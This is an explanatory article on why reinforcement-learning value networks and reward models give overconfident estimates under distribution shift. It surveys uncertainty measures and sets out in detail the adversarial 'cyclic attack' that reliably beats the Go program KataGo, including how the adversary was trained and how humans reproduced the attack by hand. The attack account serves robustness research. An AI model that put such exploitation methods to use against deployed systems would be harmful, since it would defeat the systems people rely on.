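# Overconfident Value Estimates Under Distribution Shift in Reinforcement Learning

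## Value estimates, reward models and confidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards how to act. Many agents rely on a neural network to estimate how good something is, such as how likely a Go position is to end in a win, how much reward a simulated robot will still collect if it swings a leg now, or how much a person would like a chatbot's answer. A search procedure or a second network then looks for whatever scores highest. The estimates are often good enough to produce strong play and useful answers in situations like those the network learned from. In unfamiliar situations they can be badly wrong, but the numbers look no different. An estimate is overconfident when its error is larger than the network's own output, or the uncertainty measure attached to it, allows for.

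### Values and the Bellman target

At each step the agent is in a state s (such as a board position, or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints), takes an action a, and gets a reward r and a new state s′. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. The return is the weighted sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of r₂ = 1 adds 0.81 to the return.

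A value function V(s) gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, and a value network is a neural network that predicts it. In Go the output is a probability, so 0.7 means a 70% chance of winning. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent can use Q-values to compare moves, such as one with a value of 0.7 and another with 0.4. Many agents use a policy network to choose actions and a critic to estimate Q-values.

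Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works through a tiny example. Three squares stand in a column with an exit at each end, and only the bottom exit pays, a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 the correct Q-values for moving down are 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the top. An algorithm called Q-learning finds them by moving each Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target:

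r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current estimates. All estimates start at 0. In the first episode, only the lowest square's estimate changes, rising to 1, because the agent receives a reward only there. In the second, the middle square's estimate rises to 0.9, based on the estimate for the lowest square, and in the third the top square's rises to 0.81. The estimates for the upper two squares are based on other estimates, never directly on a reward. This is called bootstrapping, and it passes on errors as readily as correct values. These errors become serious when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot check its estimates by trying the actions.

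### Reward models

No environment hands a chatbot a reward for a good answer, so developers train a substitute. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the preferred answer higher. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard version from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which answers with scores r₁ and r₂ compare as follows:

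P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1, its predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A score of 8 is therefore high or low only relative to the scores of other answers. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the data determine score differences only for the kinds of pairs that people compared.

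The predicted probability is also ambiguous. A value of 0.5 may reflect aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the outcome or label that more data would not reduce), as when people are evenly split on a pair. It may also reflect epistemic uncertainty (a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce), as when both answers are of a kind absent from the training data and their scores happen to be close. Lambert's book also describes reward models as proxy objectives, and a language model that optimizes the proxy too far can get worse at what the proxy stands for.

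### How agents leave their training data

Distribution shift occurs when a network receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. An individual input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). For value estimates, the shift has three main sources.

An opponent can cause distribution shift on purpose by steering a game into positions that the network has hardly seen. Amateur-level play has beaten the Go program KataGo this way while its win predictions stayed high. Distribution shift can also come from a fixed dataset. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience, which may cover a small part of the possible combinations of state and action. The third source is the agent's own optimization, since a policy optimized for high estimates moves towards whatever the network rates highly, including its overestimates.

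Optimization does less harm when the agent can interact with its environment during training. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) points out that an online agent that overrates an action will probably try it, receive a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets this feedback. A language model trained against a frozen reward model is in much the same position, since nobody labels its new answers as they appear.

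### Three things that go by the name of confidence

A probability near 0 or 1 is a confident prediction about an outcome. For example, a value network that outputs 0.99 predicts an almost certain win. That estimate may or may not be reliable, and an estimate of 0.5 can be just as well founded, for instance in an even position of a very common type.

People also read a high value as confidence, though it comes without an error bar. A critic may output 400 for an action whether that estimate is accurate to within 5 or to within 500. A classifier can output equal probabilities for its classes when it is uncertain, but a critic or reward model has no equivalent neutral output.

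In the remaining sense, "confident" means that the networks in an ensemble, a set trained for the same task, agree closely. Five critics whose outputs all lie between 398 and 402 are confident in this sense, which describes the estimate rather than the outcome. Their agreement shows that five random starting points led to about the same answer. The networks usually share their data and architecture, so they can all make the same mistake. They can also agree on any prediction, including that an outcome is uncertain, as when five value networks all output 0.5 for a game that could go either way.

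### Why a network can be certain far from its data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The outermost regions extend forever, and a straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters one of them and never leaves. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that from there on, a classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, change at a constant rate, and the top class's lead over the others keeps growing.

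Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has a logit of 2 at the edge of its training data, which is a probability of 0.88, and the logit grows in proportion to distance. At five times the distance, the logit is 10 and the probability is 0.99995, even though there was no training data between the two points.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, under two conditions. First, no two classes may have identical weights in the outer region, because their scores would then rise together. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. Second, the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, and by the same reasoning it does not cover Go boards or text. It fits simulated control better, because the joint speeds of a tumbling robot may go far beyond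 the range in the data.

Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides every logit by a constant, only moves the problem farther from the training data. With a constant of 2, the logit in the example reaches 10 at ten times the distance instead of five times. Changing the architecture can help more. A radial basis function network adds up bumps centred on the training points, and each bump fades with distance, so the probabilities return to an even split.

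The same straight-line extrapolation affects a critic, but a critic outputs a value, which can rise or fall without limit, rather than a probability, which saturates. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* describes layer normalization as a partial remedy. It rescales the signals inside the network before the final layer, so the output cannot exceed a bound set by the size of that layer's weights. In the book's example, a small network learns the distance from the centre for points in a circle of radius 0.5. Layer normalization keeps the network's values bounded outside the circle and prevents extreme overestimates. The bound limits how large an error can get, but it does not show which values are wrong.

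For images, boards and text, a different mechanism probably matters more. Training pushes a network to learn only the features that help with its task, so a new kind of input can have nearly the same internal features as the training data by the time it reaches the output layer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had never required it to tell them apart. A detector that measured distance from the training data in those features did barely better than guessing.

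### Choosing the maximum selects errors

Even when each action's value estimate is right on average, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its value. This is called maximization bias. For example, if ten actions are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the highest estimate has an expected value of about 1.54. With a hundred actions, it is about 2.5.

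*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows the same growth with the number of actions. It cites an older result by Thrun and Schwartz that if the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, the Bellman target for m actions is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.82γε for ten actions. This bias can reverse a decision. In an example from Murphy's overview, moving right ends the episode with reward 0, while moving left leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Moving left is worse on average, but Q-learning may still prefer it because at least one of the many noisy estimates is usually above 0.

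Overestimation gets worse when the data cover some actions better than others. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero. The data cover nine of them well, so the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, but cover the tenth badly, giving a standard deviation of 3. The tenth action has the highest estimate nearly half the time, and when it does, that estimate is about 2.5 too high on average. Fakoor and colleagues apply this reasoning to offline learning, where overestimation grows with the variance of the errors, and the variance is greatest for actions missing from the dataset. Taking the maximum therefore tends to select the actions for which the network has the least data.

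Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the ten-action example, the estimated value of the chosen action is right on average if the errors in the two sets are independent. But networks that learn from the same experience seldom have independent errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN, the well-known version for deep networks, as only a partial mitigation.

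### Families of uncertainty measure

Since the estimate carries no error bar, researchers have built several kinds of measure to supply one.

The simplest method to describe is the ensemble, in which several networks start from different random weights and learn the same task. The spread of their outputs serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. An agent can then act on one of the lower estimates instead of the average. Fakoor and colleagues describe a weighted mix of the ensemble's lowest and highest Q-values, which works as a lower confidence bound when the lowest has more weight. Lowering estimates where data is scarce or uncertainty is high is called pessimism.

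Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of predictions from one network. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, wide where the weights could change without making the fit to the data much worse, and measures how much the prediction varies across that distribution. Practitioners often apply it only to the last layer.

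Density and distance measures estimate how far an input lies from the training data, without using the network's prediction. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, is computed by fitting a Gaussian to the network's internal features for each class and measuring how far a new input lies from its center, scaled by the spread. A measure is distance-aware if it rises as inputs move away from the training data. In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), one distance-aware measure detected OOD inputs better than ensembles of four networks on every task built from a dataset on energy efficiency. However, a better model of the data does not reliably make a better detector. When Li and colleagues degraded a density model of image features step by step, detection improved at each step. They argue that having low density under the training distribution is different from having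 a higher probability under another distribution.

A learned error predictor is a second network that learns, from cases with known answers, how wrong the first network tends to be. It can in principle catch a systematic mistake that every member of an ensemble shares. However, its own estimates are unchecked outside the distribution it was trained on.

Quantile methods predict a range of outcomes, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the return, rather than one number. Conformal methods build a range from past errors. For example, if 90% of the errors on held-out cases were below 12, they attach a margin of 12 to each new prediction. The basic method's coverage guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, so it does not apply under distribution shift. Quantiles of the return are meant to describe aleatoric uncertainty, but they can fail even at that. Prasad (2026), in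 *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, restarted small Atari-style games 2,000 times from the same state for each of the agent's two best actions, and compared the real spread of returns with the predicted one. For a standard quantile agent, the predicted difference in risk between the actions had a correlation between −0.04 and 0.02 with the true difference, and none of the 735 predicted trade-offs passed the statistical test. The same procedure found a correlation of 0.92 on a purpose-built corridor with gambles of known size, so the audit could detect real risk, and the algorithm could learn it when it was large and plainly visible. Neither ensembles nor recalibration fixed the predictions in the games.

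### Three tests of a warning

Researchers judge these measures by whether they correlate with error, whether they detect out-of-distribution states, and whether using them as a penalty improves the policy.

Correlation with error is hard to measure because the error itself is hard to observe. If a value network outputs 0.5 and the player wins, the output missed the result by 0.5 but may still have been exactly right. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates regret, which is how much a prediction's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor, from the noise that no predictor could remove. Measuring regret requires something close to the true answer, such as many human labels for one image or many restarts from one state. Even restarts can give misleading results. Prasad's first audit copied the game's random-number generator along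 with the saved state, so every restart replayed the same future and all the predicted risk looked false.

The usual metric for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1; the dog detector of Li and colleagues scored 0.537. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. With an AUROC of about 0.96, it might catch 95% of OOD states at a false-alarm rate of 20%. If one state in a hundred is OOD, then 10,000 states produce 95 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. To flag bad states, a measure has to score wrongly valued states higher than correctly valued ones, with a tolerable rate of false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for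 Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the false-positive rate at 95% detection, alarms in undisturbed episodes, and the delay before an alarm. Delay matters because a signal may predict failure only late in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents on long tasks and found that their stated confidence at the final step predicted failure with a mean AUROC of 0.85, but uncertainty early in a task could not predict it.

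A measure that detects OOD inputs can still fail to track error, because the two tasks have different optimal scores. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal OOD detector is the ratio of an input's density under the new distribution to its density under the old one. This ratio does not depend on the network's prediction, so an unfamiliar input scores just as high when the network handles it correctly as when it does not. A familiar input can also be hard to predict. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with several valid labels produced high uncertainty although they came from the training distribution, and uncertainty scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

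Paplhám and colleagues found this conflict when they ranked fourteen real methods, using the software library presented in *probly* (2026), on 10,000 small images with about fifty human labels each. The correlation between the ranking by OOD detection and the ranking by regret was 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training set and 0.04 for very different ones. Random variation in training explains little of this, since the regret rankings from two random seeds had a correlation of 0.93. On a dataset of faces with estimated ages, the correlations between the two rankings were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) had earlier found that OOD detection was the only metric that did not agree with the others. These are image tasks, and the numbers may not carry over to agents, but the argument about the ideal detector does not depend on images. The kind of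 shift also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that an AUROC reflects both the quality of the measure and the particular OOD data in the test.

A penalty on value estimates improves a policy only if it changes which action the agent chooses. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 5, which is correct, and another has an estimated value of 9 but a true value of 2. Subtracting 1 from the first estimate and 6 from the second leaves 4 and 3, so the agent chooses the better action. Subtracting 3 from both leaves 2 and 6, so the agent still chooses the worse one. A penalty based on a perfect detector of OOD states can have the same problem, because it lowers the estimates for all actions in an unfamiliar state equally. It may keep the agent from entering that state, but it doesn't help the agent choose an action once there.

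A better policy also does not prove that the uncertainty measure tracked error. Almost any penalty that keeps an offline agent close to its data may help, so the gain may come from caution alone. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) is an example of how indirect the evidence can be. It judged an uncertainty estimate by the training reward of an agent running a power network, which used the estimate as an exploration bonus rather than a penalty. A good result there shows that the estimate helped the agent find new things to try, but does not establish that the estimate was accurate.

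An uncertainty estimate that correlates well with error on ordinary states may still not be a useful penalty. An agent that maximizes estimated value minus uncertainty favours actions that have both overestimated value and underestimated uncertainty. Such actions can be so rare that they barely affect an average over typical states.

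## KataGo and the cyclic attack

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays much better than the best humans, and professionals use it to analyse their games. But researchers have trained an opponent that beats it in nearly every game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of a game that it loses to this opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures all its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

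### Policy head, value head and search

David Wu, KataGo's creator, described its design in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020). A single neural network takes in the board position and has two main outputs. The policy head estimates how likely each possible move is to be good, and the value head estimates the probability of winning.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each branching point it follows the move c with the highest value of

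V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined so far after that move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, N(c) is the number of times the search has followed it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. Suppose the search has followed move A 50 times and move B 10 times, with average values of 0.6 and 0.5 and policy probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. The scores are 0.65 for A and 0.89 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average value. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move it followed most often.

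The search therefore depends heavily on the value head. Unless a line reaches the end of the game, V(c) is an average of value-head outputs, and if all of them contain the same mistake, so does the average. Searching longer helps once the tree includes positions that the value head judges correctly, such as those after a capture.

KataGo learns both outputs by playing against itself. The policy head learns to predict the moves that the search preferred, and the value head learns to predict who won. In the paper's 19-day main training run, KataGo played 4.2 million games and recorded about 241 million positions, or 57 per game. All positions from one game share the same result, so Wu describes the value head's training data as very limited, with "only one noisy binary result per entire game".

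Training penalizes each prediction by its cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. The penalty for a 50% prediction is 0.69 whoever wins. For a 99% prediction, it is only 0.01 if the prediction is right but 4.6 if it is wrong, so training strongly discourages false certainty in the positions that self-play produces. Wu also trained the network to predict which player would own each point at the end, so that a game lost because of one misjudged area would correct the network's predictions for that area. Neither method helps with positions that hardly ever occur in self-play.

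### Training an opponent against a fixed KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for such positions automatically in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022). They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Earlier work had used the same idea against simulated humanoids.

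The adversary learned by victim-play, a variant of self-play in which it played every game against the victim, KataGo. It trained only on its own turns because it was meant to exploit KataGo's moves rather than imitate them.

The adversary's search also differed from KataGo's. On its own turns, the adversary used its own policy and value heads in much the usual way, but on KataGo's turns it sampled a move from KataGo's policy head. The search could therefore favor a trap that KataGo's network was likely to fall into, even if a good player would avoid it. An ordinary search would reject that trap because it assumes a strong reply. This method models KataGo exactly only when KataGo plays without search. It underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work.

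The adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues trained it against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. For the main attack, the adversary began against an early, weak KataGo network without search and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. After eleven networks it reached the strongest reliably rated one. The researchers then increased that network's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and raised the win rate required for each step to 75%. The adversary's own network stayed small throughout and needed about 1/48 as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

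### The passing exploit

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used, nobody removes hopeless stones before scoring. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. By human convention KataGo would have won easily, but the scattered stones prevented its territory from counting. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional settings for human-style play, so the configuration does not explain the mistake.

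In 250 games without search, KataGo beat the adversary three times (1.2%). After KataGo's final move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.3, an error of about 220 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions if it trains on them.

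The exploit depended on KataGo passing, and it failed when KataGo used even a modest amount of search. The researchers added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost every game. They repeated the attack against the patched version, and the new adversary exploited a more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that loops around and connects to itself, with some of the adversary's stones inside. It then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. With 4,096 visits per move, the patched version lost 95.7% of 1,052 games and the original version lost 97.3% of 1,000. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at little more than 128 visits. Far more search lowered the adversary's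 win rate but did not stop the attack.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the researchers' minimum estimate for KataGo (15,881 days). Most of this compute went to running KataGo with large amounts of search near the end of the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary, which used 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

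The adversary is not a strong Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. On a public Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. Since KataGo beats professionals and the adversary loses to novices, the adversary's wins over KataGo must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

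*Adversarial policies in Go*, on the same website, lists ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The margins are usually large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up the loop for one capture, and has little left if that capture fails.

### The win probability during a lost game

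Wang and colleagues recorded the win probabilities from both players' value networks at each turn. KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then dropped suddenly, often one move before the adversary captured the loop. If a 99% estimate were reliable, KataGo would lose about one such game in a hundred, but at 4,096 visits it lost about 97 in a hundred.

A Go expert on the team analysed one game in which KataGo played black at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. A strong human would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary started a small square group that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74 onwards, it slowly surrounded black's stones, which came to form a loop. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the loop with a move that a player with a few months'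 experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 the loop was lost. KataGo had no realistic chance of recovery in the remaining 109 moves.

Before move 189 in this game, black was winning with correct play, so the 99% estimate was a reasonable judgment of the position, though a poor forecast of what KataGo would do next. After move 189, it was wrong about the position too. To see how long this second period lasts, the researchers examined 25 lost games in which KataGo had used relatively little search. Counting from KataGo's last chance to win, even the fastest capture took an average of 6.4 moves.

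They also plotted the cross-entropy of KataGo's predictions over the course of its games at 4,096 visits, averaging separately over games the adversary won and games KataGo won, with ordinary self-play games as a baseline. In the games the adversary won, the cross-entropy was above the baseline for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. This is compatible with KataGo's confidence collapsing one move before the capture, because play can continue long after the loop is captured. But the curve compares predictions with the final result, so it reflects both misjudged positions and failures to predict KataGo's own later blunders.

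KataGo's estimate fell in a single sudden drop in some games, but in others it swung wildly before settling on a loss. In one randomly chosen game, the swings came between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players repeatedly capture and recapture a single stone.

The adversary's predictions changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. It had trained on games of this kind, including many in which the capture failed. Its value head predicted results against KataGo, taking KataGo's blunders into account, while KataGo's value head had learned from games in which both sides played like KataGo. The gap between the two estimates is therefore only a rough measure of KataGo's error, but it shows that the danger was predictable from the board well before KataGo's estimate fell.

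### Human players repeat the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independently run version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each played at 100,000 visits per move.

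In outline, the human builds a small group where the program is likely to surround it, lets the program's stones close into a loop around it, surrounds the loop from outside, and makes the capture of the loop certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, the human must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In one game against JBXKata005, the loop still had several liberties at move 189 but could no longer escape. The bot played on and resigned only after Pelrine captured the loop at move 237.

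Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board before play begins. With nine, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had encircled a group of the bot's stones by move 141, but the encirclement had many gaps, and the bot could easily have made the group safe or captured important stones of Pelrine's. It did neither, lost the group and resigned at move 227.

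Other players have since used the attack to beat KataGo and several other top programs. These wins show that KataGo misjudges a broad class of positions, which a person can recognize and create without access to its network. The weakness does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones, whereas many attacks on image classifiers depend on exact pixel values.

### What happens when the loop is broken

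To test whether the loop itself was responsible, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop. The change did not affect which groups could survive, how many liberties they had or the best next moves, and it altered the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A simpler, hand-made position gave the same result.

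Wu ran similar tests and reported them in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. The misjudgment appeared when a surrounding group connected back to itself, and disappeared when Wu broke the loop but kept the inner group surrounded. The result was the same whether most of the loop's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group. The tests are strong evidence that the error depends on the closed loop, and not just on the size or complexity of the fight.

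Wang and colleagues then looked for the layer where the network's internal signals for the paired positions diverged. KataGo's network has about forty layers, and in the version they studied, each layer has 256 channels, or separate maps of the board. The signals were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board.

The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with one that had trained on looped positions. They also differed, but less strongly, in a pair of boards where the looped group was safe. In a control pair, where the loop was already broken on both boards, moving a stone produced no unusual difference in these channels.

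These channels respond to loops, but they may not cause the error. In other measurements, the retrained network began to diverge from the original at around layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier mistake. The comparison also did not establish what the channels compute. A stronger test would be to change their signals directly and check whether this corrects the win probability.

### Wu's explanation

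Wu believes KataGo learned to judge groups by a local rule that fails when a group forms a loop. Wu, writing on a Go forum as lightvector, compared the rule to walking along a group in every direction and counting its eyes and liberties until the group ends (*Ars Technica article about go*). On a large loop, the walk never ends, so it counts the same liberties again and again.

The comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contain a fuller version. KataGo is a convolutional network, in which each point on the board mostly receives information from its immediate neighbours at each layer. A stone could receive a liberty count from the stone to its east, add its own liberties and pass the total west. If ℓᵢ is the number of liberties that stone i adds, the message is

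mᵢ = ℓᵢ + mᵢ₊₁

The messages add up to the correct total in a row of stones because the last stone has no further neighbour. In a ring, the last stone connects back to the first, so the messages can keep going round and count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties would produce a count of 6 after one lap, 12 after two and 18 after three. A group close to capture could then look very safe, which would explain why KataGo doesn't defend it.

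A correct method would have to keep track of which points it had already counted. This is harder to learn, and self-play provides little training signal for it. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Even if the network gave the wrong side a 99% chance of winning in every such game, the average cross-entropy would rise by less than 0.005. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single eye, are common in training and cause no problems.

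KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group, which the essay gives as a reason to doubt that this explanation is complete. Wu replied that those problems are consistent with the explanation because they contain no large loop. In the same discussion, Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason, but described the specific counting rule as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". The edited positions show that loops matter, but not that the network counts liberties more than once.

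KataGo also passes information between points that are not neighbours, because some of its layers calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back to every point. These summaries could help the network judge who is ahead, but they do not obviously show whether two liberties counted in different places are the same one.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later tested whether the weakness depends on convolution. They used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games with the cyclic attack. Pelrine also beat it by hand, in a game described in *Adversarial policies in Go*. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. A transformer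 could still learn a faulty local rule, so double counting may be involved.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides treat a looped group as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the games rarely produce the result that would correct the value head.

In a more recent interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu was more cautious about the cause and said "people are not entirely sure why" neural networks make this mistake. He gave another example of a local rule that fails on loops. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by checking who controls the four points diagonal to it, but in a looped group an eye that fails this check may still keep the group alive. Applying this rule to KataGo's own loop would underrate the group's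 safety, while the attack depends on KataGo overrating it. The example supports the general idea that local rules fail on loops, but it cannot by itself explain why KataGo leaves the group undefended.

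## What could have warned KataGo

KataGo's win probability stayed above 99% in games it was about to lose, so any warning had to come from another source. Possible sources are a longer search, an extra output of KataGo's network that predicts the size of its errors, and another Go program's evaluation of the same position. Developers can also retrain the network on the positions it got wrong or build an uncertainty estimate into the search.

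### More search

KataGo loses less often when it searches more. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each of the two higher settings. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

These win rates are an imperfect measure of KataGo's judgment. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. When KataGo used one million visits, the adversary lost nine of the 50 games, but Pelrine found that in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then let the loop escape. Winning those five would have raised its win rate to 92%. When the researchers let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions,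 needing only 100 simulated visits in three of them.

To test KataGo's judgment more directly, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win in each. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

Those games came from an older adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary sets deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, even the fastest capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at one million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

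The search finds the danger late because the network's outputs determine which moves it explores. Each move's score is its average value plus a bonus that depends on the policy head's probability for it. If the value head gives every continuation about a 99% chance of winning, the averages are nearly equal, and the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy probabilities. A methods page in KataGo's repository shows a position, unrelated to loops, in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%. If all moves had equal values, that move would get about one visit in 12,500.

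The capture also lies several moves deep. Suppose it takes six particular moves, and the policy head gives each a probability of 20%. Then only about one visit in 16,000 (0.2⁶) follows the whole line. If it takes eight moves, such visits are 25 times rarer, about one in 390,000. A real search does better once the line's value starts to change, but that happens only when a visit reaches a position that the value head evaluates correctly.

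Even after the search finds the capture, KataGo can postpone it, for example with a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer. The value head may then go back to predicting an almost certain win, and the search has to refute each postponement separately. In three of the ten test positions, KataGo preferred an inconclusive move of this kind at one or more levels of search.

A large gap between the value head's estimate and the result of a search is therefore a good sign that the estimate is wrong, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that it is right.

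### KataGo's learned error predictor

KataGo's network learns to predict this gap. It has an output for the short-term value v, which estimates how the search will evaluate the game over the next few turns. During training, KataGo compares v with a weighted average of the values that the search actually produced:

z = (1 − λ)(m₀ + λm₁ + λ²m₂ + …), with λ ≈ 5/6

Here m₀ is the search's value at the current turn, m₁ its value one turn later, and so on. About two-thirds of the weight falls on the current turn and the next five. The error predictor is another output, trained to estimate (v − z)². If v is 0.9 at the start of a fight and the search values then average 0.5, the target is 0.16. If v is also 0.9 in a quiet position but the search values average 0.88, the target is 0.0004.

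The search uses the predicted error to weight its visits. A visit to a position with a high predicted error counts as less than one visit, and a visit to a position with a very low predicted error counts as more than one. Together with a change to how widely the search explores, this made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release, or enough to win about 61% of games against it. Wu also checked positions by hand and found that the predicted error was low in calm positions, rose sharply when fights broke out, and fell once they were resolved.

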